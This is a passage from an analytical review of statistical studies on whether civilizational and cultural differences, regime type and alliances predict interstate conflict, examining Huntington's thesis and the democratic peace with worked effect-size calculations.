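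Neither coefficient is statistically significant, but civilization may still have had an effect. Given the uncertainty Oneal and Russett report, the true odds ratio for the Cold War years could be anywhere from about 0.9 to 2.1. Their results contradict the idea that civilization became more important after 1989, because the estimated effect nearly disappeared.

Oneal and Russett found the same pattern when they singled out the West. During the Cold War, pairs of a Western and a non-Western state had 1.45 times the odds of a fatal dispute, a significant difference that they attribute largely to the Cold War itself. After 1989 the ratio was 1.06, and for Western and Islamic states it was 0.92. Israel's odds of a fatal dispute with an Islamic state, however, were 2.2 times as high as the other factors would predict.

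Other researchers looked at conflicts inside states, as Huntington had asked. Using data on internal conflicts up to 1999, Henderson (2005) found in *Not letting evidence get in the way of assumptions* that many of the ethnic and religious conflicts after the Cold War were between groups of the same civilization, and that the number of clashes between civilizations had fallen slightly, if at all. *Paradigm Lost*, a study of domestic conflicts up to 2001, likewise reports that civilizational conflicts were less common than other conflicts throughout, and that they did not become more violent relative to them after the Cold War.

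Che covered 1989 to 2015, more of the post-Cold War period than the other studies, and included both wars between states and wars against armed groups. Che counted a conflict in any year when fighting killed at least 25 people. With controls for borders, national power, outside military support and democracy, the odds of conflict between civilizations were about half the odds within them (odds ratio 0.49, likely range 0.30 to 0.79).

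This result is weaker than it looks, because Che's data include only pairs that fought at some point, and only the years between their first and last fighting. The Senegalese government and the Casamance separatists, for example, are in the data from 1990 to 2011. The analysis can therefore show whether fighting paused in some years, but not whether cultural difference made it more likely to start. It also makes a pair that fought a single one-year war appear more prone to conflict than two states that clash every few years, because the first pair is counted as fighting 100 percent of the time.

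Che also assigned most armed groups to the civilization of the country where they were based, so nearly all civil wars counted as conflicts within a civilization. Only 95 of the 1,378 conflict years involved a conflict between civilizations. Che then tried a second measure, based on whether at least one side regarded the other as culturally different. On this measure, 60 percent of the conflict years counted as cultural, and the odds ratio was 0.79, which is not significantly different from 1.

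The yearly figures for this second measure support Huntington more than Che's conclusion suggests. In 1989, 22 of 60 conflicts (37 percent) were cultural in this sense, compared with 46 of 60 (77 percent) in 2015. Che stresses how much the numbers rose and fell in between, but the overall increase is large. However, many of Che's examples are governments of mainly Muslim countries fighting Islamist rebels, such as Algeria and the Armed Islamic Group, and Huntington would place both sides in the same civilization. Culture may well have become more important in civil wars without those wars being fought between Huntington's civilizations.

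### Findings in Huntington's favour

Huntington thought that conflicts between civilizations were especially likely to grow into larger wars. Bolks and Stoll (2003), in *Examining Conflict Escalation Within the Civilizations Context*, tested this by estimating first how likely a pair of states was to have a dispute, and then how likely the dispute was to become a war. Before the Cold War, both were more likely for pairs from different civilizations, particularly pairs of one Islamic and one Western state. Afterwards, this was no longer true of pairs from different civilizations in general. Islamic and Western states still had more disputes with each other, but these were no more likely to escalate.

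Jakobsen and Jakobsen describe two other partly favourable studies. Jonathan Fox used data on minorities from 1945 to 1998 and found little change after the Cold War, except that conflicts between the West and Islam made up a markedly larger share of civilizational conflicts. Andrej Tusicisny found that Islamic groups took part in most years of conflict between civilizations, and called the clash "a real and important phenomenon". These shares are hard to interpret without a baseline, because Islamic countries are numerous and border several other civilizations. They would take part in many such conflicts even if they were no more warlike than other countries.

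Jakobsen and Jakobsen thought that Chiozza's data might not test Huntington's claim fairly, because Huntington was mainly concerned with the bloodiest conflicts and Kosimo includes disputes without any violence. They repeated the analysis with wars alone (197 pair-years) and again found fewer between civilizations. Among neighbours on opposite sides of the Cold War, however, a difference of civilization did not go with fewer wars, because the relevant coefficients nearly cancelled out (−2.52 + 1.64 + 1.02 = 0.14). Disputes between civilizations were no more likely than others to escalate into war.

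Jakobsen and Jakobsen also objected to how participants are counted. Kosimo records the 1991 Gulf War as a war between only the United States and Iraq, although a large coalition fought. They added the other states that intervened in each war and extended the period to 2005. The share of pairs from different civilizations was then 64 percent, compared with 55 percent in Chiozza's data. They call this result tentative because they had no control variables for the added pairs. The two figures also cover different kinds of conflict, participants and years. The 64 percent is still well below the share of all pairs that are from different civilizations.

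Gokmen provides the best statistical evidence for Huntington. *A Test of Huntington's Thesis* (2012), the published version of Gokmen's draft, reports that a difference of civilization made a dispute 63.6 percent more likely after the Cold War, even with geographic, political, military and economic controls. It reports no significant effect during the Cold War or over the whole period from 1816 to 2001, although the draft had reported an increase for the whole period.

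The 63.6 percent increase is relative to a very small risk. The corresponding figure in the draft is 71 percent. Gokmen describes it as 71 percentage points, but the draft's tables show that it is relative to the average risk of a dispute, which was about 0.025 percent a year. Belonging to different civilizations added about 0.018 percentage points, or roughly two additional disputes in every 10,000 pair-years.

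The draft's tables also show how much the result depends on the controls:

| Controls in the model for 1992–2001 | Pair-years | Added risk from a difference of civilization |
|---|---|---|
| Geography | 152,312 | 70% |
| Geography, colonial and legal history, democracy | 118,614 | 24% (not significant) |
| The above, plus power, alliances and past conflict | 118,609 | 1.5% (not significant) |
| The above, plus income and trade | 48,183 | 71% |

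The effect almost disappears when Gokmen adds political and military controls, then returns with the economic ones. Income and trade may have been masking it. The change in sample could also explain its return, because Gokmen lacked economic data for many countries and the last model uses less than half as many observations as the one before. Countries without such data are rarely a random selection. Separating the two explanations would require running the model without income and trade on the smaller sample, and the draft's tables don't include that test.

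The change of sample seems to me the more likely explanation. In this model, disputes were more likely between countries with unequal incomes and less likely between those that traded a lot. If countries of different civilizations have more unequal incomes and trade less, the economic controls should have reduced the effect of civilization.

A simpler comparison does support Gokmen without using the economic data. It records only whether each of about 15,300 pairs of countries had any dispute between 1992 and 2001. With controls for geography, colonial ties and legal systems, pairs from different civilizations were 70 percent more likely to have had one. But this comparison does not control for democracy, alliances or military power, and in the yearly data the effect shrank when Gokmen included them.

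*Clash of civilizations demystified* (Gokmen, 2019) later found that countries from different civilizations had a higher risk of conflict with each other both before and after the Cold War. It also found evidence that ideology and the superpowers' camps suppressed this added risk during the Cold War, which agrees with Huntington's account. But after the Cold War, language was the part of civilization that mattered most, not religion, which Huntington considered a civilization's defining feature. A language barrier could cause conflict through misunderstanding, even between countries with similar values.

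### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they cover different years and count different things.

| Study | Years after the Cold War | Conflicts counted | Result for different civilizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russett and colleagues | 1990–1992 | All militarized disputes | No increase, over 1950–1992 as a whole |
| Henderson and Tucker | 1989–1992 | Wars between states | No significant difference |
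| Chiozza | 1990–1997 | Disputes, including non-violent ones | Fewer disputes, as during the Cold War |
| Oneal and Russett | 1990–2001 | Disputes with at least one death | No significant difference |
| Gokmen | 1992–2001 | Displays and uses of force | More disputes, with economic controls |
| Che | 1989–2015 | Fighting with at least 25 deaths, including armed groups | Less fighting, among pairs that had fought |

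Oneal and Russett may disagree with Gokmen because they counted different kinds of conflict. Both used data up to 2001, so the years cannot explain the disagreement. Oneal and Russett required at least one death, whereas Gokmen also counted cases in which a state only displayed its forces. When Gokmen looked at wars alone, a difference of civilization had no significant effect after the Cold War. Similarly, Bolks and Stoll found that Islamic and Western states had more disputes, but not more escalation. States from different civilizations may therefore have had more disputes in the 1990s without more fighting. That would be the reverse of what Huntington expected, since he thought conflicts between civilizations would be the most violent.

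Wars are also too rare to settle the matter. Gokmen had only 20 for the period after the Cold War, so classifying a few countries differently could change the result. Huntington's descriptions allow different classifications. Gokmen put Israel and the Philippines in the West, and grouped Japan, Ethiopia and Haiti in a single category of "lone" states. Chiozza put Israel and the Philippines in a leftover category, along with Nigeria and Kenya. In Gokmen's scheme, Israel's conflicts with its neighbours are clashes between the West and Islam, and the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea that began in 1998 is also a clash of civilizations. So is Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia, because Cambodia counts as Buddhist, but China's invasion of Vietnam a few weeks later is not.

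A single war can also enter the data many times. In Gokmen's draft, pairs of a Western and an Orthodox state account for 138 of the 415 disputes between civilizations after the Cold War, more than any other pairing. NATO's war with Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999 probably supplied many of them, since each member that took part forms a separate pair with Yugoslavia. A regression that treats these pairs as independent will overstate the amount of evidence. Controlling for alliances does not solve the problem, because the usual variable records only whether the two opponents are allied with each other, not whether a state joined the war because of its alliance with another state.

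Studies also disagree about which controls to include. Jakobsen and Jakobsen point out that controlling for democracy and economic development may remove part of civilization's own effect. When they controlled only for power and geography, wars between civilizations were still less common than wars within them, though the difference was no longer statistically significant. Their data therefore still do not support Huntington's prediction, but the choice of controls may affect the size of other studies' estimates.

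### What yes-or-no categories cannot show

About 82 percent of the country pairs in Gokmen's data are from different civilizations, and the analysis treats them all as equally different. Germany and Greece get the same value as Germany and China, because Greece is classed as Orthodox. Germany and the Philippines count as culturally the same. If conflict depends on how far apart two cultures are, a variable with only two values will miss much of the effect. In *Cultural Distance and Interstate Conflicts*, Bove and Gokmen regard this as one reason the evidence on Huntington's thesis is ambiguous.

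Civilizations also differ in religion, language, history and institutions, so a higher risk of conflict between civilizations would not be evidence that differing values cause it.

Finally, a country's civilization hardly ever changes in these data, but its relations with other countries do. The West is the clearest case. Gokmen counts 419 disputes among Western states between 1816 and 2001, more than among the members of any other civilization. Only about 45 took place after 1945, and ten after the Cold War. The countries were as Western in 1914 as in 1990, but the number of democracies among them had changed, and so had their alliances.

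## Studies that measure how far apart two cultures are

Finer measures of culture have not settled whether cultural difference leads to conflict between states. Countries that differ more in language or values, or share fewer folktales, have had somewhat more disputes with each other. But countries whose populations are more closely related by ancestry have also had more disputes, the opposite of what Huntington's thesis implies. Most of these findings are compatible because the measures capture different things. Nearly all the effects are small compared with that of a shared border. Only one measure uses the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, authority, family and politics. That measure rests on a few thousand observations.

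### Shared religion, language and ethnic group

Gartzke and Gleditsch divided culture into three traits. For every pair of states between 1950 and 2001, they recorded whether the two had the same main religion, the same main language and the same largest ethnic group. These are still yes-or-no variables, but they separate things that a civilization lumps together. About 37 percent of pairs share a main religion, largely because more than half of all countries are mainly Christian. Only about 4 percent share a main language, and 3 percent a largest ethnic group. The regression estimates the odds that a new militarized dispute begins, with controls for distance, wealth, trade, democracy and relative economic size. Raising e to the power of each coefficient gives these odds ratios:

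| Feature of the pair | Coefficient | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Same main religion | −0.385 | 0.68 |
| Same main language | 0.423 | 1.53 |
| Same largest ethnic group | 0.318 | 1.37 |
| Shared border, or less than 150 miles of water between them | 2.039 | 7.7 |
| At least one major power | 2.087 | 8.1 |
| Alliance | −0.165 | 0.85 (significant only at the 10 percent level) |

Countries with the same religion had fewer disputes, but those with the same language or ethnic group had more. For a pair such as Iraq and Kuwait, which share all three, the coefficients add up:

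−0.385 + 0.423 + 0.318 = 0.356, and e^0.356 ≈ 1.43

The odds of a dispute between two culturally similar states are about 1.4 times the odds for an otherwise similar pair that shares none of the three cultural traits. Gartzke and Gleditsch think that similar states have more to quarrel about because they often claim the same inheritance. The governments in Beijing and Taipei have both claimed to be the true China, and several Arab governments have competed to speak for the Arab world. None of the cultural traits is nearly as strongly associated with disputes as a shared border or the presence of a major power.

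The lower risk among countries of the same religion comes mostly from pairs of Christian countries. Compared with a religiously mixed pair, two mainly Christian states had about half the odds of a dispute (0.55), two mainly Muslim states had 1.4 times the odds, and two mainly Buddhist states had 2.6 times. Pairs of states where most people follow traditional animist religions, all in Africa, had a tenth of the odds. Gartzke and Gleditsch attribute the animist pairs' low odds to governments too weak to fight abroad, not to the religions themselves.

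Peace among Christian states may also have a political explanation. When Gartzke and Gleditsch added a measure of how similarly two states vote at the UN, the odds ratio for Christian pairs rose to 0.98 from 0.84, leaving practically no effect. They conclude that a shared religion reduces conflict only where states have developed some sense of community, as in European integration. However, the voting data end in 1996, so this model loses about a quarter of the observations. They also acknowledge that people who believe in deep cultural divisions would attribute similar votes to shared culture.

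They also calculated the yearly risk of a dispute between neighbouring states that are typical in other respects. After 1992 it was 1.3 percent for a Christian and a Muslim state, the same as for two Christian states, and 3.2 percent for two Muslim states. From 1986 to 1991, around the end of the Cold War, the risk for Christian and Muslim neighbours was 3.1 percent. Huntington published his article soon after this temporary rise.

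The risk of a dispute depended more on whether one state's main group was a large minority next door than on whether the two states shared a culture. The odds of a dispute doubled if the largest language group in one state was the second-largest in the other. For religious groups the odds were 1.8 times as high, and for ethnic groups the effect was unclear. Among neighbours of different religions after 1992, the yearly risk of a dispute was 1.5 percent without such a group and 5.6 percent with one. Gartzke and Gleditsch explain that when a state mistreats a minority, the minority's kin may govern the state next door, though they do not always intervene. During the Albanian revolt in Macedonia, Albania's government was unwilling to support the rebels, which helped to prevent a larger war.

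D'Amato and Russo also find more conflict between two countries when the ethnic groups they share make up more of their combined population. *Future is history*, which examines nationalism in Europe after Napoleon, finds that disputes and territorial claims become more likely where a state could claim another state's land because its own national group lives there. The division of an ethnic group by a border may be the best-supported cultural cause of conflict between states, but it depends on where the border runs, not on how far apart two national cultures are, and it has no obvious counterpart in negotiations over AI.

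### Distance in language and values

Bove and Gokmen replaced yes-or-no variables with five continuous measures and tested them on militarized disputes between 1950 and 2000. For language, they used an atlas that describes up to 139 features of each of 2,650 languages. Each feature scores 0 if two languages match and 1 if they differ, and the language barrier is the average of these scores. If 40 out of 100 features differ, the barrier is 0.40, which is about average. One version compares official languages, and another compares the most widely spoken ones. The score measures differences in structure rather than whether speakers can understand each other. Japanese and Turkish, for example, both put the verb at the end of the sentence, but few speakers of one can follow the other.

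Two more measures use scales of national values that the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede published in 1980. The scales measure how far a society accepts hierarchy, how uncomfortable it is with uncertainty, how much it prefers achievement and assertiveness to cooperation and modesty, and whether people are expected to look after themselves or depend on a group. Bruce Kogut and Harbir Singh combined the differences between two countries on these scales into a single index. Their formula assumes that the scales are unrelated, which may be wrong, so Bove and Gokmen also tried a version by Yener Kandogan that allows for correlations between them.

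The World Values Survey supplies the fifth measure. It places each country on two dimensions that account for more than 70 percent of the differences between cultures in the survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion, deference to authority and national pride, to secular and rational ones. The second runs from a concern with economic and physical security to a concern with self-expression and the quality of life. The distance between two countries is

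√[(difference on the first dimension)² + (difference on the second)²]

Two countries that differ by 0.8 on one dimension and 0.6 on the other are √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1.0 apart, which is the average distance in the data.

In the main model, all five measures go with more disputes:

| Measure | Pair-years | Added risk per unit | Added risk per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official languages | 197,422 | 25% (not significant) | 5% |
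| Most widely spoken languages | 203,166 | 65% | 13% |
| Hofstede's scales | 83,409 | 14% | 13% |
| Hofstede's scales, corrected for overlap | 83,409 | 11% (10 percent level) | 9% |
| World Values Survey | 4,568 | 129% (10 percent level) | 44% |

The percentages are relative to an average risk of about 0.66 percent a year. Bove and Gokmen report effects of 10 to 129 percent per unit, but a unit means something different on each measure. For languages, one unit is the full distance between two identical languages and two with nothing in common. The last column multiplies each effect by the measure's standard deviation, which is roughly the typical gap between a pair of countries and the average pair. On that scale, four of the five effects are between 5 and 13 percent, and the exception is the survey measure.

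This estimate is also by far the least certain. The survey covers few countries, so this test has only about 2 percent as many observations as the tests of language. The coefficient is 2.80, with a standard error of 1.54. For an increase of one standard deviation in cultural distance, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 7 percent lower odds of a dispute to seven times higher odds. Bove and Gokmen warn against reading much into the size of the effect.

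The evidence for the survey result looks stronger in other versions of the model. The result is significant at the 5 percent level when the sample includes only neighbours and pairs that include a major power, and when Bove and Gokmen use Gartzke and Gleditsch's control variables. It is significant at the 1 percent level in a simpler linear model. But the restricted sample has only 930 observations, and the coefficient varies from 1.5 to 7.8 across the logistic models. Pairs of countries whose values differed more probably had more disputes in these data, but the results don't establish how many more.

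Another problem is that the surveys and the conflict data overlap by only a few years. Bove and Gokmen report that the surveys took place between 1998 and 2006, while the conflict data end in 2000 or 2001, so some answers came after the disputes they are supposed to explain. D'Amato and Russo object that conflict can change people's answers, since a group that has lost a war may put more weight on religion or revenge. Bove and Gokmen reply that culture changes too slowly for this to matter much. This reply is in tension with one of their reasons for using the surveys, which is that migration has changed modern societies dramatically within a few decades.

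Hofstede's scales provide better evidence that values matter. The original index is significant at the 5 percent level or better in every version of the model. The corrected index should be more accurate, but it is never significant at the 5 percent level, and it has no significant effect among neighbours and pairs that include a major power, which account for most of the danger.

The results for language are harder to interpret. Using Gartzke and Gleditsch's controls, Bove and Gokmen find more disputes between countries whose languages differ more, whereas Gartzke and Gleditsch found more disputes between countries with the same language. Both could be right if the relationship is not a straight line. The few pairs that share a language may have many disputes because they claim the same territory or legitimacy, while among other pairs, larger language differences may make misunderstanding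 more likely. Neither study tests this, and the effect of language disappears in the linear model.

Bove and Gokmen find that cultural distance makes a dispute more likely to start but has no significant effect on whether it escalates.

*Cultural Distance Between Subnational Regions is Associated With Higher Conflict* uses World Values Survey data from more than 260,000 people in 95 countries between 2005 and 2022 to compare groups within countries by region, ethnicity, religion, education, income and class. Across 54,600 versions of the analysis, only differences between regions were consistently associated with bad outcomes, including a greater risk of civil conflict. Differences between ethnic or religious groups were mostly harmless. The proposed explanation is that people with different values get along if they meet regularly, but not if they live apart. The populations of different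 countries also live apart, so the result is compatible with a similar effect between states. But regions of one country share a government, which gives them a source of conflict that separate states lack.

### Distance in ancestry

Spolaore and Wacziarg used genetic distance to measure how long ago two populations separated. After a population splits, random genetic changes build up independently in each part, so the genetic difference between them grows roughly in line with the time since the split. They used only neutral genes, which natural selection does not favour or weed out, so the measure reflects how closely two populations are related and does not imply that any gene makes people fight. Of the 42 populations in the data, the Danes and the English are closest, with a genetic distance of 0.0021, and the Mbuti of Central Africa and the people of Papua New Guinea are furthest apart,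 at 0.4573. For countries with several ethnic groups, they calculated the expected distance between two people picked at random, one from each country.

In the 2013 version of their paper, Spolaore and Wacziarg examined 13,175 pairs of countries. Between 1816 and 2001, 744 of the pairs had a dispute in which at least one side displayed or used force, and 275 fought a war. More than half of the warring pairs were in the most closely related quarter of all pairs. Only ten were in the least related quarter, and seven of those involved South Africa. Spolaore and Wacziarg think the real conflict in those seven cases was between European powers and South Africa's ruling minority of European descent.

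Related populations tend to live near each other, which explains much of the pattern. Without controls, a one-standard-deviation increase in genetic distance went with a 69 percent lower probability of ever having a dispute. After Spolaore and Wacziarg controlled for borders, distance, access to the sea, colonial ties and similar factors, the reduction was 24 percent. Past conquests might also have mixed the populations of old enemies and made them look related. When the two researchers corrected for this by using the populations of 1500, the reduction rose to 37 percent.

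Spolaore and Wacziarg also tested whether geography could explain why closely related populations fight more. The effect was larger within Europe, where armies could reach most countries by land or sea, than in the world as a whole. It also held for pairs of countries without a common border and for pairs with no European member. Among neighbours, however, there was some evidence that closer relatives fight less, though they warn that too few neighbours were in conflict to be sure. Such a reversal would matter because neighbours are much more likely to fight than other pairs.

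The 24 percent probably overstates the effect for another reason. It comes from comparing pairs of states that ever had a dispute with pairs that never did, but some states had nearly two centuries to fight and others only a few decades. Many African countries became independent around 1960, and their populations are genetically distant from those of Europe. They may seem more peaceful partly because they had less time to fight. In yearly data, which avoid this problem, the effect is about half as large, and it falls to 8.5 percent after controls for alliances, democracy and past peace. For 1953 to 2000 it is 6.6 percent. Spolaore and Wacziarg suggest instead that the effect shrinks because conflict is much rarer in any single year than over the whole period.

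Spolaore and Wacziarg's explanation, that related populations want the same territory and resources, depends on those populations having similar preferences. Klaus Desmet and colleagues found some support for this in Europe, where genetically closer populations gave more similar answers to 430 questions from the World Values Survey. In their 2016 article, Spolaore and Wacziarg add that rulers have more reason to conquer people like their own, because the two populations will disagree less afterwards about how to be governed. They support both explanations with evidence on natural resources and on changes of territory, including decolonization.

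In these data, the further apart two countries were on a family tree of religions, the less likely they were to have had a dispute, and the same was true of ancestry. Language differences had no effect once the model included ancestry. Ancestry did not affect how violent a conflict became after it had started.

### Similar folktales

D'Amato and Russo compared cultures by the stories people tell. They used a catalogue by the folklorist Yuri Berezkin that lists about 2,500 motifs, such as episodes, images and plots, and the ethnic groups that have each one. To compare two groups, a program takes each motif from the group with fewer motifs, finds the most similar motif in the other group's tradition, and scores the match. The similarity of the two traditions is the sum of these scores divided by the number of distinct motifs across the two traditions.

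Suppose one group has two motifs and another has three. They share one motif, which scores 1, and the first group's other motif partly resembles one of the second group's, which scores 0.5. The groups have four different motifs in all, so their similarity is (1 + 0.5) ÷ 4 = 0.375. To compare countries, D'Amato and Russo average over all the ethnic groups in each. Latvia and the Central African Republic are the least similar, at 0.02, while Austria and Switzerland score 0.86.

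D'Amato and Russo use conflict data from 1816 to 2010. They rank pairs of countries by similarity and compare a pair a quarter of the way up the ranking, such as Angola and Australia, with one three quarters of the way up, such as Mexico and Spain. The yearly probability of a dispute is about 34 percent lower for the more similar pair, after controlling for distance, borders, democracy, wealth, past colonial ties, lasting characteristics of each country, and events that affected all countries in a given year. Wars may have driven some groups into the countries where they now live, so D'Amato and Russo also calculated similarity using only groups whose ancestral homes lie within a country's present borders. The difference was then 23.7 percent. *On the Historical Roots of Interstate Conflicts* (2026), the version in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports the same main finding.

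Folktales have an advantage over surveys because most are much older than the wars in the data. But groups that trade, intermarry or live under the same empire also exchange stories, so shared tales may be a sign of long peaceful contact rather than a cause of peace. D'Amato and Russo accept that ancient contact shaped the tales, and assume that it now affects conflict only through the beliefs it left behind. That is a strong assumption, even with their many controls for geography.

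To test whether the beliefs matter, they built one index from motifs about things that help people cooperate, such as promises, threats, punishment and reputation, and another from motifs about war. Conflict was lower between peoples with similar tales of cooperation, but not between those with similar tales of war. This fits their theory that peoples with common traditions know better what to expect of each other. However, the cooperation index is so close to the index of all tales (a correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.52 for the war index) that it might predict conflict for the same reasons as the full index, whatever the tales are about.

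Countries with more tales in common also formed more alliances, joined more of the same international organizations, depended more on trade with each other and voted more alike in the UN General Assembly. When they had a dispute, they more often ended it by negotiation. These results are closer to rule-making than anything in the studies of civilizations. However, the analysis of UN votes appears to control for how democratic each country is, but not for the difference between the two, so countries with similar traditions may vote alike partly because they have similar regimes.

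D'Amato and Russo found no significant effect of folktales on conflict for the years after 1990, which limits what the study can show about the present. They also separated disputes over territory from disputes over other matters, such as a country's political regime, and found the effect only for territory, so the study offers less evidence about conflict over rules.

### How the findings fit together

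The studies disagree about religion and language more than about anything else. The table gives the results for countries that are more alike.

| Trait | Gartzke and Gleditsch | Bove and Gokmen | Spolaore and Wacziarg | D'Amato and Russo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | Fewer disputes | Not tested | More disputes | No clear effect |
| Language | More disputes | Fewer disputes in most models | No effect | No clear effect |
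| Values | Not tested | Fewer disputes | Not tested | Not tested |
| Ethnic group or ancestry | More disputes | Not tested | More disputes | More disputes |
| Folktales | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Fewer disputes |

The results for religion may differ because the studies cover different periods. Gartzke and Gleditsch's data start in 1950, after the main Christian powers of western Europe had stopped fighting each other. Spolaore and Wacziarg's data start in 1816 and so include both world wars, in which mainly Christian countries fought on opposite sides. If so, religion has no constant effect, and whether countries of the same faith get along depends on the politics of the period.

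The findings on ancestry and folktales are compatible. When D'Amato and Russo put both in the same regression, both effects remained. A 1 percent increase in the similarity of folktales went with a 0.9 percent lower probability of a dispute, and a 1 percent increase in genetic distance went with a 1.5 percent lower probability. The two measures can differ because populations that separated recently may have little contact afterward, while populations that separated long ago may exchange stories for centuries. D'Amato and Russo give India and Pakistan, Ethiopia and Somalia, and Iran and Saudi Arabia as examples of closely related populations with very different tales, and each pair has had disputes. Such peoples may come into conflict because they want the same things but do not trust each other.

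"Cultural distance" is too broad a term for a prediction. Ancestry is at best an indirect measure of values, since some closely related groups give very different answers to the World Values Survey. Folktales are better evidence of past contact than of what people now want from their governments. Only Bove and Gokmen's study directly addresses whether differing values cause conflict, and only where it uses Hofstede's scales or the survey.

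D'Amato and Russo found that genetically closer countries had more disputes, but also voted more alike at the UN, formed more alliances and joined more of the same organizations. They mention this almost in passing, but it is the most interesting result for rule-making. The theory of rival goods and shared rules predicts this pattern.

The evidence from actual disputes is less favourable to the theory, which implies that related populations should fight more over territory and less over policy. Spolaore and Wacziarg found that related populations had more disputes of both kinds. Countries with similar folktales also fought less over territory rather than more. A possible defence of the theory is that the non-territorial disputes involved one state threatening or using force to change another's government or policies, which is not much like bargaining over a common rule.

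### How large the effect is

These percentages are relative to a very low risk. In Bove and Gokmen's data, an increase of one standard deviation on Hofstede's scales raises the yearly risk of 0.66 percent by 13 percent, or about nine disputes in every 10,000 pair-years. The survey measure would add about 29, though the true figure could be far higher or below zero. In Spolaore and Wacziarg's data, an increase of one standard deviation in genetic distance lowers the average risk of 0.72 percent by 8.5 percent, or about six disputes in every 10,000 pair-years.

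The effect of folktales is larger. The average risk of a dispute in D'Amato and Russo's data is 0.78 percent a year, and a 34 percent reduction would lower it to about 0.51 percent. A pair of countries would then have a dispute about once in 194 years instead of about once in 128. This is a substantial change over the long run, but it would help little in predicting whether two particular governments will have a dispute in the next decade.

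Small changes in risk can still add up across the world. If the cultures of all countries moved apart by a standard deviation, nine more disputes per 10,000 pair-years would mean about 15 more pairs in dispute every year, because there are nearly 17,000 pairs of states. Nothing in these studies suggests that cultures are moving apart in this way.

Material interests can have much larger effects. *Asymmetric oil*, by Caselli, Morelli and Rohner, reports that conflict between neighbours is three to four times as likely when one has oil near the border and the other has none as when neither has any. It summarises the research paper *The Geography of Inter-State Resource Wars*, which reports that the presence and location of oil are important predictors of conflict after the Second World War. Oil is a rival good, as advanced chips are, so the comparison suggests that the location of a scarce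 resource can matter far more than an ordinary difference in culture. The comparison is rough because it sets an extreme difference in resources against a moderate difference in culture.

The estimates of culture's effect also depend on which factors the researchers control for. Bove and Gokmen control for alliances, trade and similar UN votes. D'Amato and Russo leave these out of their main model because they regard them as ways a common culture keeps the peace. Their 34 percent estimate therefore includes any effect that works through alliances or trade, while Bove and Gokmen's smaller estimates mostly exclude it. *Do birds of a feather deter better* (2025) suggests that culture can affect conflict through alliances. Between 1816 and 2011, states were less likely to become targets of disputes or wars if their defensive alliances were with culturally similar countries. The proposed reason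 is that such allies can agree on rules that suit them all and settle their own quarrels, which makes their promise to defend each other more credible.

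## Regime type and alliances as predictors of conflict

Regime type predicts conflict between states better than civilization or cultural distance does. Democracies have almost never fought wars against each other, and most studies find that two autocracies also have fewer disputes than a democracy and an autocracy do. This is roughly what we would expect if states took sides by ideology. But researchers still disagree about whether democracy causes the peace, and differences in regime type may have mattered less as democracies became more common. Alliances are harder to interpret because states consider likely conflicts when they choose allies, and they choose partly by culture.

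### The democratic peace and its size

Political scientists call the near absence of war between democracies the democratic peace. Democracy Action Lab's *The Influence of Democracy on International Peace* (2025), a review of the research, traces the first test to Dean Babst, who in 1964 examined 116 major wars between 1789 and 1941 and found none between two independent countries with elected governments. The finding applies only to pairs of democracies. Zeev Maoz and Nasrin Abdolali found in 1989 that democracies were about as likely as other states to start or join disputes, and that they started conflicts with non-democracies.

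The size of the democratic peace effect depends on what counts as conflict. Imai and Lo (2021), in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, calculated that a hidden cause would have to be 47 times more common among democratic pairs than among other pairs to explain away the lower rate of war between democracies. They called the link between democracy and peace at least five times as robust as the one between smoking and lung cancer. However, militarized disputes of all kinds were only about 2.5 times as likely in other pairs as in democratic ones, so a much weaker hidden cause could explain that difference.

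Gartzke and Weisiger (2012), in *Permanent Friends?*, give estimates for disputes of all kinds between 1816 and 2000, with controls for distance, borders, alliances and power. They score each country from 0 (full autocracy) to 10 (full democracy). The relevant part of their equation is

log(odds of a dispute) = … − 0.071 × (lower score) + 0.109 × (higher score)

For two full democracies the terms add up to −0.71 + 1.09 = 0.38. The table compares the three kinds of pair.

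| Pair | Sum of the terms | Odds of a dispute, compared with a mixed pair |
|---|---|---|
| Full democracy and full autocracy | 1.09 | 1 |
| Two full democracies | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Two full autocracies | 0 | 0.34 |

These differences are larger than most of those between culturally similar and dissimilar countries, although they are between the two extremes of the scale. Surprisingly, autocratic pairs had the fewest disputes. The gap between autocratic and democratic pairs is only modestly significant and disappears in other versions of the model, so the evidence is stronger that pairs with similar regimes had fewer disputes than pairs with different ones.

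### Institutions or values

One explanation of the democratic peace is institutional. Voters can punish a leader who makes a public threat and then backs down, so a democratic leader's threats are more believable. In the bargaining model, this makes a deal easier to reach because each side can better predict what the other will do. Parliaments and public debate also slow the decision to use force, which leaves time to negotiate.

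The other explanation is that democracies may extend their norms of peaceful compromise to countries they believe share them. John Owen argued that peace depends on whether two countries see each other as liberal. By this reasoning, the United States and Britain could fight in 1812 because they did not regard each other as liberal democracies. This is hard to test because a war can change how each side describes the other. Henderson noted in *The democratic peace through the lens of culture, 1820-1989* that earlier studies had nevertheless found more support for norms than for institutions.

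If norms explain the peace between democracies, a value divide might explain what looks like an effect of regime type. Survey researchers use the term "emancipative values" for the importance people give to personal freedom, equality and having a say in decisions. People who hold these values may be more likely to demand democracy and less willing to support a war against others who hold them. Shared values would then be the real cause of the peace, and joint democracy mostly a sign of them. But causation could also run the other way, since growing up in a democracy may lead people to value freedom.

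Conflict data can hardly separate these possibilities, because countries with strong emancipative values are mostly democracies and surveys cover few countries before the 1990s. Bove and Gokmen's survey measure left them with so few observations that one would expect only about 30 disputes in the sample.

*Make Two Democracies and Call Me in the Morning* (Chiba and Gartzke, 2021) describes survey experiments in which researchers asked people about a hypothetical military action and varied whether the target was a democracy. People in democracies were less willing to support attacks on democracies. In 2018 Bell and Quek repeated one of these experiments in China and found the same reluctance. If such attitudes decided policy, democracies should also have fewer conflicts with autocracies, but they do not. A likely reason is that publics have less influence over autocratic governments. If so,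 public values affect policy only where institutions give the public influence.

### Is democracy the cause?

Christopher Layne examined crises in which democracies came close to war, such as the dispute between Britain and the United States over the Venezuelan border in 1895–96. He found that leaders weighed power and security, and that public opinion and parliamentary debate showed little sign of a norm against fighting another democracy. Erik Gartzke has argued that economic development and open financial markets explain the peace between democracies, because advanced economies depend on wealth that an invader cannot easily seize. Largely on the basis of Imai and Lo's analysis, Democracy Action Lab nevertheless concludes that democracy is a primary cause of this peace.

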